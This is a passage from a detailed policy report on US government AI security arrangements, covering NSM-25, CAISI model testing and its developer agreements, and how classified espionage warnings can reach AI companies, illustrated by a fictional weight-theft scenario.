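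Executive Order 14110 did require companies to report the results of their safety tests, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) explained, and officials could have used the voluntary tests to check those results. But the two arrangements barely overlapped, because Trump revoked the order and ended the reporting requirement a month before 21 February 2025, the earliest deadline for testing work in section 3.3(c) to (g). The revocation also affected the Institute's second contact role, which concerns "dual-use foundation models", because the memorandum took its definition of that term from the order. Officials could have kept using the definition, but the order that contained it was no longer in force.

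Voluntary testing has advantages for the government too. Companies may send engineers to explain a model they have volunteered, rather than handing over the minimum and involving their lawyers, as they might under compulsion. The Institute had already obtained agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 without any power to demand them. But the government has least control over the companies it most needs to test, those that care little about safety or are in a hurry to release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns of the same problem with Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, which could leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part.

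### Warnings about spies

The Institute's role did not extend to telling developers about foreign espionage. Section 3.2, on foreign intelligence threats, does not mention the Institute, and it includes the Commerce Department only as one of the departments that had to help ODNI find weak points in the AI supply chain. The Institute is also not among the bodies that section 3.3(h)(ii) required to publish guidance on cyber threats to AI.

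Section 3.3(e)(iv) covers findings about what a model could do to the public, so it does not fill the gap. A warning that an engineer is copying a model's weights for a foreign government concerns a threat to the company, and it would be just as urgent if the model were harmless.

Even the fact sheet, which described the Institute in broad terms, covered threat information and the Institute's role in separate paragraphs. Sullivan also separated the two subjects in his speech, mentioning the Institute later, when he discussed standards and testing.

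Government agencies could still have combined the two kinds of information. The Institute's tests would show which models were most dangerous, and therefore most useful to a foreign military or intelligence service. The Institute could share those findings with other agencies "as appropriate", and ODNI could have used them to decide which companies most needed protection. But the memorandum did not direct anyone to combine the information, or specify who should contact the company if they did.

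## How can a classified warning reach a private company?

An intelligence agency can warn a company by removing whatever makes a report classified and passing on the rest, or by letting someone at the company read the classified version. Editing the report this way usually removes the details the company's security team most wants. Someone who reads the classified version gets those details but can't repeat them to colleagues. US law permits both methods, but a company has no right to either.

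### Getting the warning out of the agency

The originator of an intelligence report is the agency that collects the intelligence and writes the report. It sets the report's classification, or level of secrecy, and can also mark it "Originator Controlled", which means other agencies need its consent to pass the report on. If the NSA intercepts a message about an AI company and sends the FBI a report with that marking, the FBI needs the NSA's consent before sharing the report's contents with the company.

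The agency that wrote a classified report can share its warning through a tearline, a version that keeps the substance and leaves out how the agency learned it. The name comes from paper reports that put the shareable text below a line where the reader could tear the page. The agency could instead declassify the report, but that would end its secrecy for everyone, including the foreign intelligence service it describes, so the agency has little reason to do so while its source is still useful.

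ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive that was still on FAS's list of intelligence directives in July 2026, sets the rules for tearlines, which are versions of classified reports written for wider release. An originator-controlled report that contains threat information must normally include one. If that tearline isn't suitable, another agency can request a different one, stating who will read it and why. The originator generally has seven days to answer a routine request, or 24 hours if the threat to Americans or the country is imminent. The requesting agency may propose wording, subject to the originator's approval. If the originator refuses, it must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. The Director of National Intelligence can settle disputes that the agencies can't resolve themselves.

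When the threat is espionage, an agency could cite the directive both as a reason to warn a developer and as a reason to tell it almost nothing. The directive requires raw threat information that identifies a specific American target to come with an unclassified tearline, which can be read without a clearance. But it also lets originators leave counterintelligence information out of tearlines, and a warning about foreign spies is very likely to contain some.

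The company can't ask for a tearline itself, so it depends on an official who has read the report and thinks to ask.

### Letting someone at the company read it

eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the federal rule on secrets in private hands, sets three conditions for access to classified information. The government must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the person must have a "need-to-know".

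Officials determine eligibility, which people usually call a personnel clearance, by investigating someone's background and deciding whether to trust that person with secrets up to a certain level. Need-to-know is narrower and depends on whether the person's work requires a particular piece of information. A developer's security chief may hold a Top Secret clearance from an earlier government job, but she can't use it to browse reports about her new employer. The agency has to decide that she needs a given report.

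A company that wants to work with classified information on a regular basis also needs a facility clearance, the government's approval of the company itself. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company can't apply for its own. A government agency or a contractor that already has one must sponsor it, and the company must need the information for a legitimate government purpose. The rule also requires the company to:

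- exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories;
- obtain clearances for its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats, the last two of whom must be US citizens;
- satisfy officials that foreign owners or influence don't make its access contrary to the national interest.

Even after a company is cleared, it can't keep secret documents on its premises until officials separately approve how it will protect them. A developer with a classified defence contract will already have gone through this process, but one that sells only to the public may have no one to sponsor its clearance.

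Officials have ways around the full process. They can grant an interim facility clearance while investigations continue, or a limited one for a single narrow purpose if the sponsoring agency explains why the need is compelling and formally accepts the risk. The Department of Homeland Security also runs a separate programme for critical infrastructure, in which it can clear employees and share classified information about cyber threats. Under the regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, the department does much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. eCFR gives banks and power plants as examples of eligible companies. The government's list of critical infrastructure sectors does not include AI as a separate sector, so a developer would probably have to qualify as an information technology company.

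The quickest option is a one-time read-in. An official invites one named person to a government office, where she signs a non-disclosure agreement and reads the report but cannot keep a copy. The industrial security rule does not stop agencies from granting access, under other presidential orders, to "any individual designated by them". If a company with no cleared staff faces an urgent threat, this may be the only way to convey the details in time.

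### What the 2015 Act adds

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports sharing in both directions. It has the same initials as CISA, the Homeland Security agency, but is unrelated to the agency's name. The Act mainly covers "defensive measures" against cyberattacks and "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that help to identify an attack, such as the internet address an intruder is using.

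The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* required four senior officials to write procedures jointly. These had to promote the timely sharing of classified indicators with cleared company staff, and the timely sharing of any indicators that could be declassified with a wider range of companies. They also had to cover warning an organisation about threats to it, where appropriate. All such sharing is subject to the protection of intelligence sources and methods, so the originator can still refuse. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, receiving one warning does not entitle a company to another.

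Companies get firmer guarantees under the U.S. Code. If a private company follows the Act, nobody can sue it for monitoring its own systems or for sharing or receiving indicators. To keep this protection when it reports an indicator to the government by email, web form or automated feed, a company generally has to use the Homeland Security process, even if it would rather deal with an agency it knows. The exceptions are follow-up discussions of an indicator it has already shared and reports to its own regulator. The president may open a second channel at another agency, but not at the NSA or anywhere else in the Defense Department.

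The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, also bars agencies from making their warnings conditional on a company sending indicators in return, and from withholding a contract because a company sends none.

The Act is poorly suited to threats that don't involve computers. If a foreign intelligence officer befriends an engineer at a conference, there may be no indicator to share until the engineer copies a file. The results of a test for biological weapons risk aren't indicators either. Much of the information that the 2024 memorandum was meant to get agencies and developers to share therefore falls outside the Act.

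In early December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire on 11 December. Congress had first set it to expire on 30 September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that it lapsed briefly during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, before temporary funding bills revived it. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not taken up its own version by November. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributed the delay in long-term renewal to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any such renewal to include a provision on speech. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul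 as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing another funding bill, to last until late March. That bill could extend the Act again, but by early December they had not reached a deal.

If the Act lapsed, reports from companies would suffer more than warnings from the government. Agencies don't need the Act to write tearlines or brief cleared employees, because they can do both under presidential orders and ODNI directives. Companies would lose their protection from lawsuits for information they shared after the lapse, but not for information they had shared before it.

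### The service for defence contractors

The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already offers free, ongoing services to Defense Department contractors and subcontractors, and to other companies with access to the department's non-public information. It scans their internet-facing systems for weaknesses, shares threat intelligence with them and provides a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites.

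The filter avoids part of the secrecy problem. If the NSA learns that a foreign service is using a particular web address, it can have the address blocked without telling anyone at the company how it found out. The filter also blocks thousands of other addresses, so a blocked connection reveals little to the foreign service. But the filter can't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, and the company still won't know from it whether anyone is targeting the company specifically.

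A developer qualifies through its defence work, regardless of how valuable its models are. A company with a small Pentagon contract is eligible, but a rival with a better model may not be if it has no such contract. The 2026 memorandum promises AI companies support similar to what defence contractors receive.

### A worked example

Halden, the fictional developer from the testing example, keeps the weights of its newest model in a data centre that an outside firm maintains. On a Monday, the NSA reads an email from a foreign intelligence officer to his superior. The officer writes that he has bought a stolen login for one of the maintenance accounts and plans to start copying the weights on Saturday, in small pieces, through a rented server in Rotterdam.

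The NSA sends an originator-controlled report to the FBI. On Tuesday the FBI asks for a tearline that it can give to Halden. A routine request could take until the following Tuesday, three days after the copying starts, so the FBI marks this one urgent. The NSA then has until Wednesday to reply. The table shows what each version could contain.

| Version | Who could read it | What it could say | What Halden's security team could do |
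|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared officials, and perhaps one Halden employee at a read-in | The officer's name, his email, the stolen account, the Rotterdam server and the date | Disable the account and block the server, without telling colleagues why |
| Unclassified tearline | Anyone the FBI gives it to at Halden | A foreign service may try to steal Halden's model weights soon through a maintenance account; source "potentially credible" | Reset every maintenance login, restrict copying and search the logs for small, repeated transfers |
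| Public advisory | Anyone, including the foreign officer | Foreign services want AI model weights and sometimes get in through suppliers | Review suppliers' access when time allows |

The full report is the most precise version and the most dangerous to use, because perhaps only three people know which account the officer bought. If Halden disables only that account on Thursday, the officer may well conclude that someone is reading his email. The tearline is less precise but gives Halden enough information to protect the weights. Halden resets all forty maintenance logins and calls it a scheduled security check. The officer loses access along with everyone else and has no particular reason to suspect that his email was the source.

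The security team can also use the tearline to search their own logs. If they find a trial transfer to Rotterdam, they have evidence that didn't come from the NSA. They can discuss it with colleagues, block the server openly and report its address through the Homeland Security process. Other developers can then receive the address without learning anything about the intercepted email.

The public advisory would have made little difference by Saturday. Its use is for the companies that the officer might try next.

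### What protects the company's information

Halden's report may include details useful to a competitor, such as where it stores its weights and how its network works. Under the 2015 Act, sending an indicator to the government doesn't waive trade secret protection, and Halden can designate the indicator as proprietary. Agencies must withhold it from anyone who requests government records under the Freedom of Information Act. They may use it only for purposes listed in the 2015 Act, including cybersecurity and the prosecution of espionage and trade secret theft. They can't use it to regulate Halden's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing rules specifically about cybersecurity.

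A 2002 law also protects information about critical infrastructure. It lets the Department of Homeland Security accept such information from companies while limiting its public disclosure (Federal Register, 2006). The current rule covers voluntary submissions made through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (eCFR, *Purpose and scope*).

A model's test results, or access to the model, usually fall outside both laws, so a developer has to rely on more general ones. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. A developer can also negotiate a non-disclosure agreement before it hands anything over, specifying which officials may see the material and when they must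 delete it. This is the most adaptable protection, but it depends on what the agency will sign. None of these safeguards would help much if a foreign intelligence service broke into the agency's computers.

### Objections to sharing intelligence with companies

Intelligence officers worry most about losing sources. A company has many employees and no experience of hiding what it knows, and the foreign intelligence service described in a warning may already have someone inside who could pass it on. This risk is a strong argument against circulating full reports but a weaker one against tearlines, because the originating agency controls their wording and can limit them to one or two readers. Withholding a warning protects the source, but it can also leave a developer unaware of a threat to its model weights, which can't be made secret again once copied.

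Another complaint is that secret briefings favour companies with cleared staff. These are likely to be large firms with government contracts, and a warning about a new method of attack is commercially valuable to them. Congress at least wanted to know how widely access had spread, since the U.S. Code required a report counting the clearances authorised. Unclassified tearlines and one-time read-ins reduce the advantage, but officials choose whom to invite and can easily overlook a small developer they have never met.

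AI research teams employ many foreign nationals, who generally can't get a US clearance. A cleared security chief might know that a storage system is under attack but be unable to tell the engineer who runs it. She can still give instructions without explaining them, such as telling all administrators to change their passwords. That may work for a day or two, but it works badly for larger changes, such as redesigning a data centre. A vague warning about insiders may also lead managers to suspect everyone from one country. An agency can make this less likely by naming the account or project at risk, if it knows which one it is.

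Vagueness is the hardest problem, because the details that make a warning useful are often the ones that would expose the source. ODNI's directive allows originators to label a source's credibility "undetermined". A security team that receives several such warnings, with no account, date or method to check, may reasonably stop treating them as urgent. It would help to involve a cleared employee who understands the company's systems. The directive lets the requesting agency propose language for a particular recipient, and the employee could tell that agency which details matter. In Halden's case, the words "maintenance account" are more useful than the officer's name.

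Despite these problems, Anthropic (2025), in a March 2025 submission to the White House, asked for both classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence community. It proposed modeling them on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which companies in a sector such as banking use to exchange warnings with each other and the government. The channels would carry reports of foreign actors misusing AI models, as well as ordinary cyber threats. Anthropic also asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry. The company stood to benefit from these changes, although faster clearances would not help its foreign researchers. Having both channels still makes sense, because one cleared employee can help an agency write a warning that the rest of the company can read.

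## What was carried out before the memorandum was rescinded?

The AI Safety Institute tested new models with their developers' cooperation and set up a taskforce of agencies to help it. Both efforts continued under Trump. The institute's main guidance for developers was still a draft three months before the deadline. Much of the intelligence agencies' work was secret, so outsiders can't tell how much they finished. The 2024 memorandum stayed legally in force for 589 days, 501 of them after Trump revoked the executive order that called for it.

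### Why revoking the order left the memorandum standing

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) listed it among the 78 Biden orders and memoranda being revoked. NSM-25 was not on the list.

The order and the memorandum were legally separate. The order had only told officials to draft the memorandum, which Biden then issued under his own authority as president. Revoking the order therefore cancelled an instruction that officials had already carried out, and the memorandum stayed binding until a president changed or rescinded it.

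The revocation still removed some of the requirements the memorandum relied on. For example, the Institute's guidance for developers was supposed to build on guidelines issued under the order. NIST could keep using those guidelines, but no order now required it to develop them.

The Institute was more secure than many people assumed. Commerce announced it a day after Biden signed the order but created it under the department's own longstanding powers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The group expected the Institute's staff to continue their work unless Trump told Commerce to change course, though it also predicted "intense scrutiny".

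### The reviews of 2025

Trump had left the memorandum in force without endorsing it. In section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148, he directed his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum issued under Biden for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The adviser had 45 days, until 6 March, to recommend which ones to rescind.

Three days after Trump took office, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) required three advisers to review all policies, directives and other actions taken under the revoked Executive Order 14110, and to identify any that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". The review covered NSM-25 because Biden had issued it to fulfil section 4.8 of that order.

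However, Executive Order 14179 directed agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind any agency actions that the advisers identified, but they couldn't rescind NSM-25 because it was a president's directive. They could at most change their own rules under it or propose that Trump change it. The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI, but didn't require a similar revision of NSM-25.

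Agencies had to work out for themselves which instructions still applied. FedScoop reported that the order left unclear the status of a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power and other AI resources. In NSM-25, Biden had separately told the foundation to use that pilot, and this instruction was still in force. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the foundation was carefully reviewing all the executive orders.

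Trump issued a second list of revocations on 14 March, eight days after the national security adviser's deadline. The White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) cancelled 18 more Biden actions, including two national security memoranda, NSM-3 on the foreign policy workforce and NSM-18 on arms exports. Like the first list, it did not revoke NSM-25.

Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counted 91 Biden executive orders that Trump revoked in January and February 2025, a pace it described as unprecedented in modern times. It sorted the March revocations into themes such as climate, labour rights, equity and the use of emergency powers. Given how many orders Trump revoked, his omission of NSM-25 from both sets of revocations looks deliberate, though he may only have decided to wait.

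The second list shows what Trump revoked but not what his adviser had recommended. The adviser may have wanted to keep NSM-25, or to rescind it once a replacement was ready. The latter fits better with what happened, since Trump rescinded and replaced it in a single document. But that was fifteen months after the review was due, and opinion in the White House could have changed by then.

On a Just Security podcast about Trump's early AI policy, a speaker listed the memorandum among the parts of Biden's policy that were "still in place". The White House later gave its reasons for rescinding it in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which calls the memorandum outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

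### What one analyst expected

In January 2025 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, published *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025), which forecast what Trump would do with the memorandum. The forecast was Shaw's own opinion, not the organisation's. He counted more than 80 compulsory assignments in the memorandum and tried to predict which would survive.

Shaw expected Trump to cut the provisions on bias and discrimination first. He thought the testing provisions might last because they put no obligations on companies, unlike the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. He was more confident that the provisions on foreign threats would last, including the review of intelligence priorities and the work on the AI supply chain, because both parties wanted to protect American technology from China. But he warned that Trump might find it easier to repeal the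 whole document and replace the parts he wanted.

Much of this proved right. Testing continued, and when Commerce described the Institute's new role in June 2025, it did not mention discrimination. Trump also eventually replaced the memorandum in full. Shaw did not predict how long it would remain unchanged, but he wrote that if rescinding it was not a priority, Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out some provisions or to carry them out differently.

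The fact that the memorandum remained in force is therefore weak evidence that anyone was following it. A deadline could have been cancelled without any change to the public text, and officials could have carried out a task because they thought it useful, regardless of what the memorandum required.

### The calendar

Biden left office on day 88, two days before the first of the main information-sharing deadlines.

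| Day | Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 October 2024 | Biden issues the memorandum |
| 88 | 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office, revokes Executive Order 14110 and orders a review of Biden's national security memoranda |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Recommendations on intelligence priorities due |
| 91 | 23 January 2025 | Trump orders the review of actions taken under Executive Order 14110 |
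| 120 | 21 February 2025 | NSA and Energy Department testing capabilities due |
| 133 | 6 March 2025 | National security adviser's recommendations on rescissions due |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | Tests of two unreleased models, testing guidance, first nuclear evaluation and critical-nodes list due |
| 222 | 3 June 2025 | Commerce announces that the Institute will become CAISI |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | First reports to the president due |
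| 272 | 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan |
| 558 | 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with three more developers |
| 589 | 5 June 2026 | Trump rescinds and replaces the memorandum |

The memorandum required the NSA and the Energy Department to have new testing capabilities ready by 21 February, when the national security adviser was still considering it for rescission. A cautious manager might have delayed hiring or spending until the review was over. The April deadlines fell after the review, when the memorandum had survived two rounds of revocations but nobody could be sure it would remain in force.

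### Tests of unreleased models

The Institute's best-documented work under the memorandum is its testing. It had until 22 April 2025 to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. It and its British counterpart published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The testers had access to both models before the public did.

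On a strict reading of the deadline, these published reports describe only one qualifying test by the Institute. Anthropic released its model on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden issued the memorandum, so the testing before release had already taken place. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, within the period. The memorandum required the Institute only to "pursue" tests, however, and it had clearly done that.

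The published tests also did not cover everything Biden had asked for. The two institutes tested both models for biological and hacking risks and for their ability to develop software and AI. Biden had also wanted tests of whether models could help with chemical weapons or carry out malicious actions on their own. The software tests provide indirect evidence about the latter, because a model that can write and run complex programs needs less human help.

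The memorandum also probably did not cause this testing. The Institute had signed its agreements with both companies in August 2024 and had finished testing one of the two models before Biden issued the memorandum, which turned an existing practice into a standing duty. The duty would have mattered more if a later Commerce Secretary had wanted to end the tests, but Howard Lutnick, who held the job under Trump, kept them.

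CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total shows that testing went well beyond two early trials, but not that CAISI tested 40 different models before their release, because the announcement describes evaluations both before and after release, and testers may have examined one model several times. The announcement also doesn't date the evaluations, so it is unclear how many the Institute had completed by April 2025.

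### The TRAINS taskforce

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden issued the memorandum, the Institute launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its first members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. The Defense Department's members included the NSA, and the Energy Department's included ten national laboratories.

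The Institute needed a taskforce because other agencies had much of the expertise for its tests, although Biden had not specifically ordered one. Those agencies already had to send the Institute their test results within 30 days. On the taskforce, they could also help choose the questions before a test and compare the answers afterwards.

TRAINS continued after Biden left office and the Institute was renamed CAISI. In May 2026, NIST described it as a group of experts from different agencies, convened by CAISI and focused on AI and national security. Evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the group. TRAINS is probably the clearest example of the memorandum's aims leading to a lasting arrangement, though it doesn't show whether agencies met the 30-day rule.

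### Guidance for developers

The Institute partly completed its guidance. In January 2025 it published a second draft of its guidelines on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models. The draft covered how developers should assess dangerous capabilities and check their safeguards. The public had until 15 March to comment, which left the Institute 38 days to revise the text before the memorandum's deadline of 22 April.

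Developers got much of the practical benefit from a draft, because they could follow its advice before NIST approved a final version. But the draft fell short of the memorandum, in which Biden had told the Institute to "issue" guidance. A company choosing between a draft and its own methods also had good reason to wait, especially while the new administration was reviewing the policy behind the draft.

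The Institute also had to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' general abilities by the same date. Some related work again came later, when CAISI asked for public comments on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests, in which software puts a fixed set of questions to a model and scores the answers (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such practices help testers get comparable results. They could also help someone build the set of measures for science, mathematics, coding and reasoning that Biden wanted, but they are not that set themselves.

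Edwards also described a partnership that CAISI formed in March 2026 with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to find ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. An old difficulty with government tests is that neither the developer nor the agency wants to give the other its confidential material, which is the model in one case and the secret test questions in the other. If the methods work, both could learn the result without sharing that material. That would make classified testing easier to agree on, but the work was at an early stage in March.

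The memorandum also directed several security agencies to publish unclassified guidance on threats to AI systems. In May 2025, the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI, CISA and foreign partners published advice on protecting the data used to train and run AI. It covered dangers such as "poisoned" data, which an attacker has altered to make a model behave badly. This was the kind of guidance Biden had ordered, and it appeared four months after he left office. It addressed only part of the subject, and the order was open-ended, so no single document could fulfill it.

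### NSA and Energy Department testing

Anthropic said in August 2025 that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration had been assessing the company's models for nuclear risks since April 2024, six months before the memorandum. This existing partnership with one developer made it easier for the department to meet the order to build a testing capability by February 2025. The partnership does not show whether the department could test any frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, as the memorandum also required.

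It is harder to judge whether the NSA had its classified hacking tests ready by 21 February, because the agency could have built them without announcing them. Its place on the TRAINS taskforce gave it access to the people running the unclassified tests, but that does not prove it had finished its own.

Trump ordered classified cyber benchmarking in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, more than fifteen months after that deadline. The order shows that the White House wanted more classified testing in 2026, but it does not show what the NSA could do in 2025. The NSA might have failed to build what Biden asked for, but it is just as possible that it had a working test and that Trump wanted to apply it to more models, with firmer rules about which ones.

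### The list of critical nodes and the reports

ODNI's list of weak points in the AI supply chain would have helped a saboteur, so there was good reason to keep it secret. The same applies to the recommendations on intelligence priorities. ODNI could have finished both on time without any public record of it.

Shaw thought the White House would probably complete the recommendations on intelligence priorities before Trump's inauguration, which fell two days before the deadline. That was a reasonable guess, since Biden's staff knew when they were leaving and had good reason to hand over finished work. Even if they did, Trump would decide whether to use it.

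The critical-nodes list was due three months into Trump's term, so his officials would have had to finish it. Completing it in April 2025 would have met the deadline, but they also had a continuing duty to update the list and reduce the risks.

The reports to the president are similarly hard to trace. The first round was due on 21 July 2025. Trump rescinded the memorandum before the second was due a year later, so at most one round was compulsory. Any agencies that reported would have been answering to Trump for orders from Biden, some of which Trump's appointees had publicly criticised by then.

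### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

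Lutnick's description of the Institute was misleading, because it had no power to regulate. He may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy more broadly, which had included compulsory reporting. The duties that followed differed much less from the earlier ones than his words suggested.

| Subject | 2024 memorandum, section 3.3 | June 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, biological and chemical risks | Lead voluntary, unclassified tests | Kept |
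| Models acting without human direction | Include in tests | Not named, though the listed risks are only examples |
| Privacy, discrimination and free expression | Include in tests where appropriate | Omitted |
| Guidance | Safety, security and trustworthiness, including social harms such as harassment | Narrowed to measuring and improving security, with help for industry on voluntary standards |
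| Findings that a model could endanger the public | Main channel to the developer | Not mentioned |
| Yearly report to the president | Required | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI systems | No specific task | Added: assess their abilities, their spread and any hidden malicious behaviour |
| Foreign regulation | No specific task | Added: oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" rules on American technology |

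The duties the statement left out still applied, because Biden had assigned them in a presidential directive that was still in force, and a Commerce Secretary's press release can't override one. CAISI was still supposed to report to Trump the following month, for example. But the list showed CAISI's staff their own department's priorities, and staff with limited time usually focus mostly on those.

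The Institute had looked mainly for dangers in models that American developers brought to it. CAISI was also supposed to assess how capable adversaries' models were, who was using them, and whether they contained backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider take control of a model or make it misbehave. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Such evaluations don't require the developer's cooperation if the model is publicly available, and their main readers are governments and potential customers.

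In the statement, the Department of Commerce also said that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and for joint research on using and securing commercial AI systems. This role was slightly broader than the one in the memorandum, which covered testing and findings of danger. NIST (2025) repeated the new wording in a presentation to its advisory committee that month.

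Commerce attributed the change to Trump's direction and Lutnick's decision, and did not cite the memorandum as the source of the role. NIST was more explicit in May 2026, when it wrote that CAISI had received the designation "under the direction of" Lutnick. So from June 2025, the contact role rested on the department's authority as well as on Biden's memorandum. Developers would still have a contact for testing if Trump rescinded the memorandum.

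The statement directed CAISI to work with the intelligence community on evaluating AI systems and on evaluation methods. Like the memorandum, it did not make CAISI the contact for warnings about spies.

### The AI Action Plan

In Executive Order 14179, Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write a plan for American leadership in AI. The White House published it on 23 July 2025. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the plan covers deregulation, chip manufacturing, cybersecurity, diplomacy and national security assessments of AI. A few of its recommendations deal with sharing information.

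The plan's most concrete proposal was for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which the Department of Homeland Security would lead together with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. The center would share intelligence about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure sectors such as power and banking. The plan also recommended that agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they knew about with private companies, using existing systems for reporting software flaws where possible.

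Four months earlier, Anthropic had asked for channels between AI developers and the intelligence community. The proposed center would instead mainly serve companies that run vital services, many of which use AI but do not build frontier models. A bank could learn from the center that attackers had found a way to manipulate an AI system it had installed. But a warning that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit an engineer at an AI laboratory would be of little use to electricity companies.

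Another recommendation was closer to the October 2024 fact sheet. It was for the Defense and Homeland Security departments, CAISI and the intelligence community to work with leading American developers on protecting their technology from hackers, insiders and other threats. The Trump administration was now publicly recommending much of what the Biden White House had said its memorandum ordered. But the plan only recommended actions and set no deadlines, so it was weaker than a directive requiring a named official to warn a named group of companies.

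The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers. In May 2026, NIST cited the plan as a reason for renegotiating its agreements with developers.

It is less clear what happened to the sharing recommendations. Neither NIST's May 2026 announcement nor the public text of the 2026 memorandum mentions the AI-ISAC, so it is uncertain whether Homeland Security had started work on it. In the memorandum, the White House gave the Defense and Energy departments, ODNI and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. Almost a year after the plan, Trump evidently thought the existing arrangements for protecting developers were not enough.

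### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, increasing the number of developers it had arrangements with from two to five. The new agreements allowed CAISI to do research with the companies and evaluate their models before and after release. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had also renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

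According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not include every frontier company or provide for the public to see how the testing was done. The new agreements addressed the first point, a long-standing criticism, by bringing in three large developers. However, the announcement included no commitment to publish the results, so outsiders would still depend on what CAISI and the companies chose to release.

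The agreements also showed how far testing had developed. Developers "frequently" gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST. Using these versions makes a test more informative. If testers ask the public version of a model to break into a telephone network and it refuses, they learn something about its safeguards, but not whether it could do the job. With a version that doesn't refuse, they can find out what the model would offer to a thief who had stolen the weights and removed the safeguards.

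A developer takes a risk when it hands over a model without safeguards, because a leak would release a more dangerous version than the one it sells. Companies often did so anyway, which suggests they trusted CAISI's security and saw some benefit in the results. A test without safeguards can overstate the danger to the public, since most users will only use the protected version. Testers need both versions to tell how much of the risk the safeguards remove.

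The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. The memorandum had left that work mainly to the NSA and the Energy Department. Under the new agreements, a developer could arrange access through CAISI for tests that used secret questions or data, and experts from other agencies could take part. NIST did not report how many classified tests had taken place, and the agreements do not guarantee that a company will submit its next model.

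NIST wrote that the agreements supported "information-sharing", by which it meant helping developers improve their products and the government understand what AI could do. It did not mention warnings about foreign intelligence services. It cited Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan as the basis for the agreements, but not NSM-25, which was still in force. The testing programme no longer depended on the memorandum when Trump rescinded it a month later.

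## Which provisions survived the replacement of June 2026?

Trump ended the 2024 memorandum completely, but he carried several of its aims into two new directives. In the 2026 memorandum (NSPM-11), he told four agencies to form partnerships with AI companies to protect their technology, and left the agencies to decide whether to share threat intelligence. In Executive Order 14409, he continued voluntary testing for hacking risks and let the NSA's director decide which models are powerful enough to need it. He did not renew the orders to test for biological, chemical and nuclear risks, the 30-day rule for passing on test results, or the yearly reports to the president.

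### The rescission

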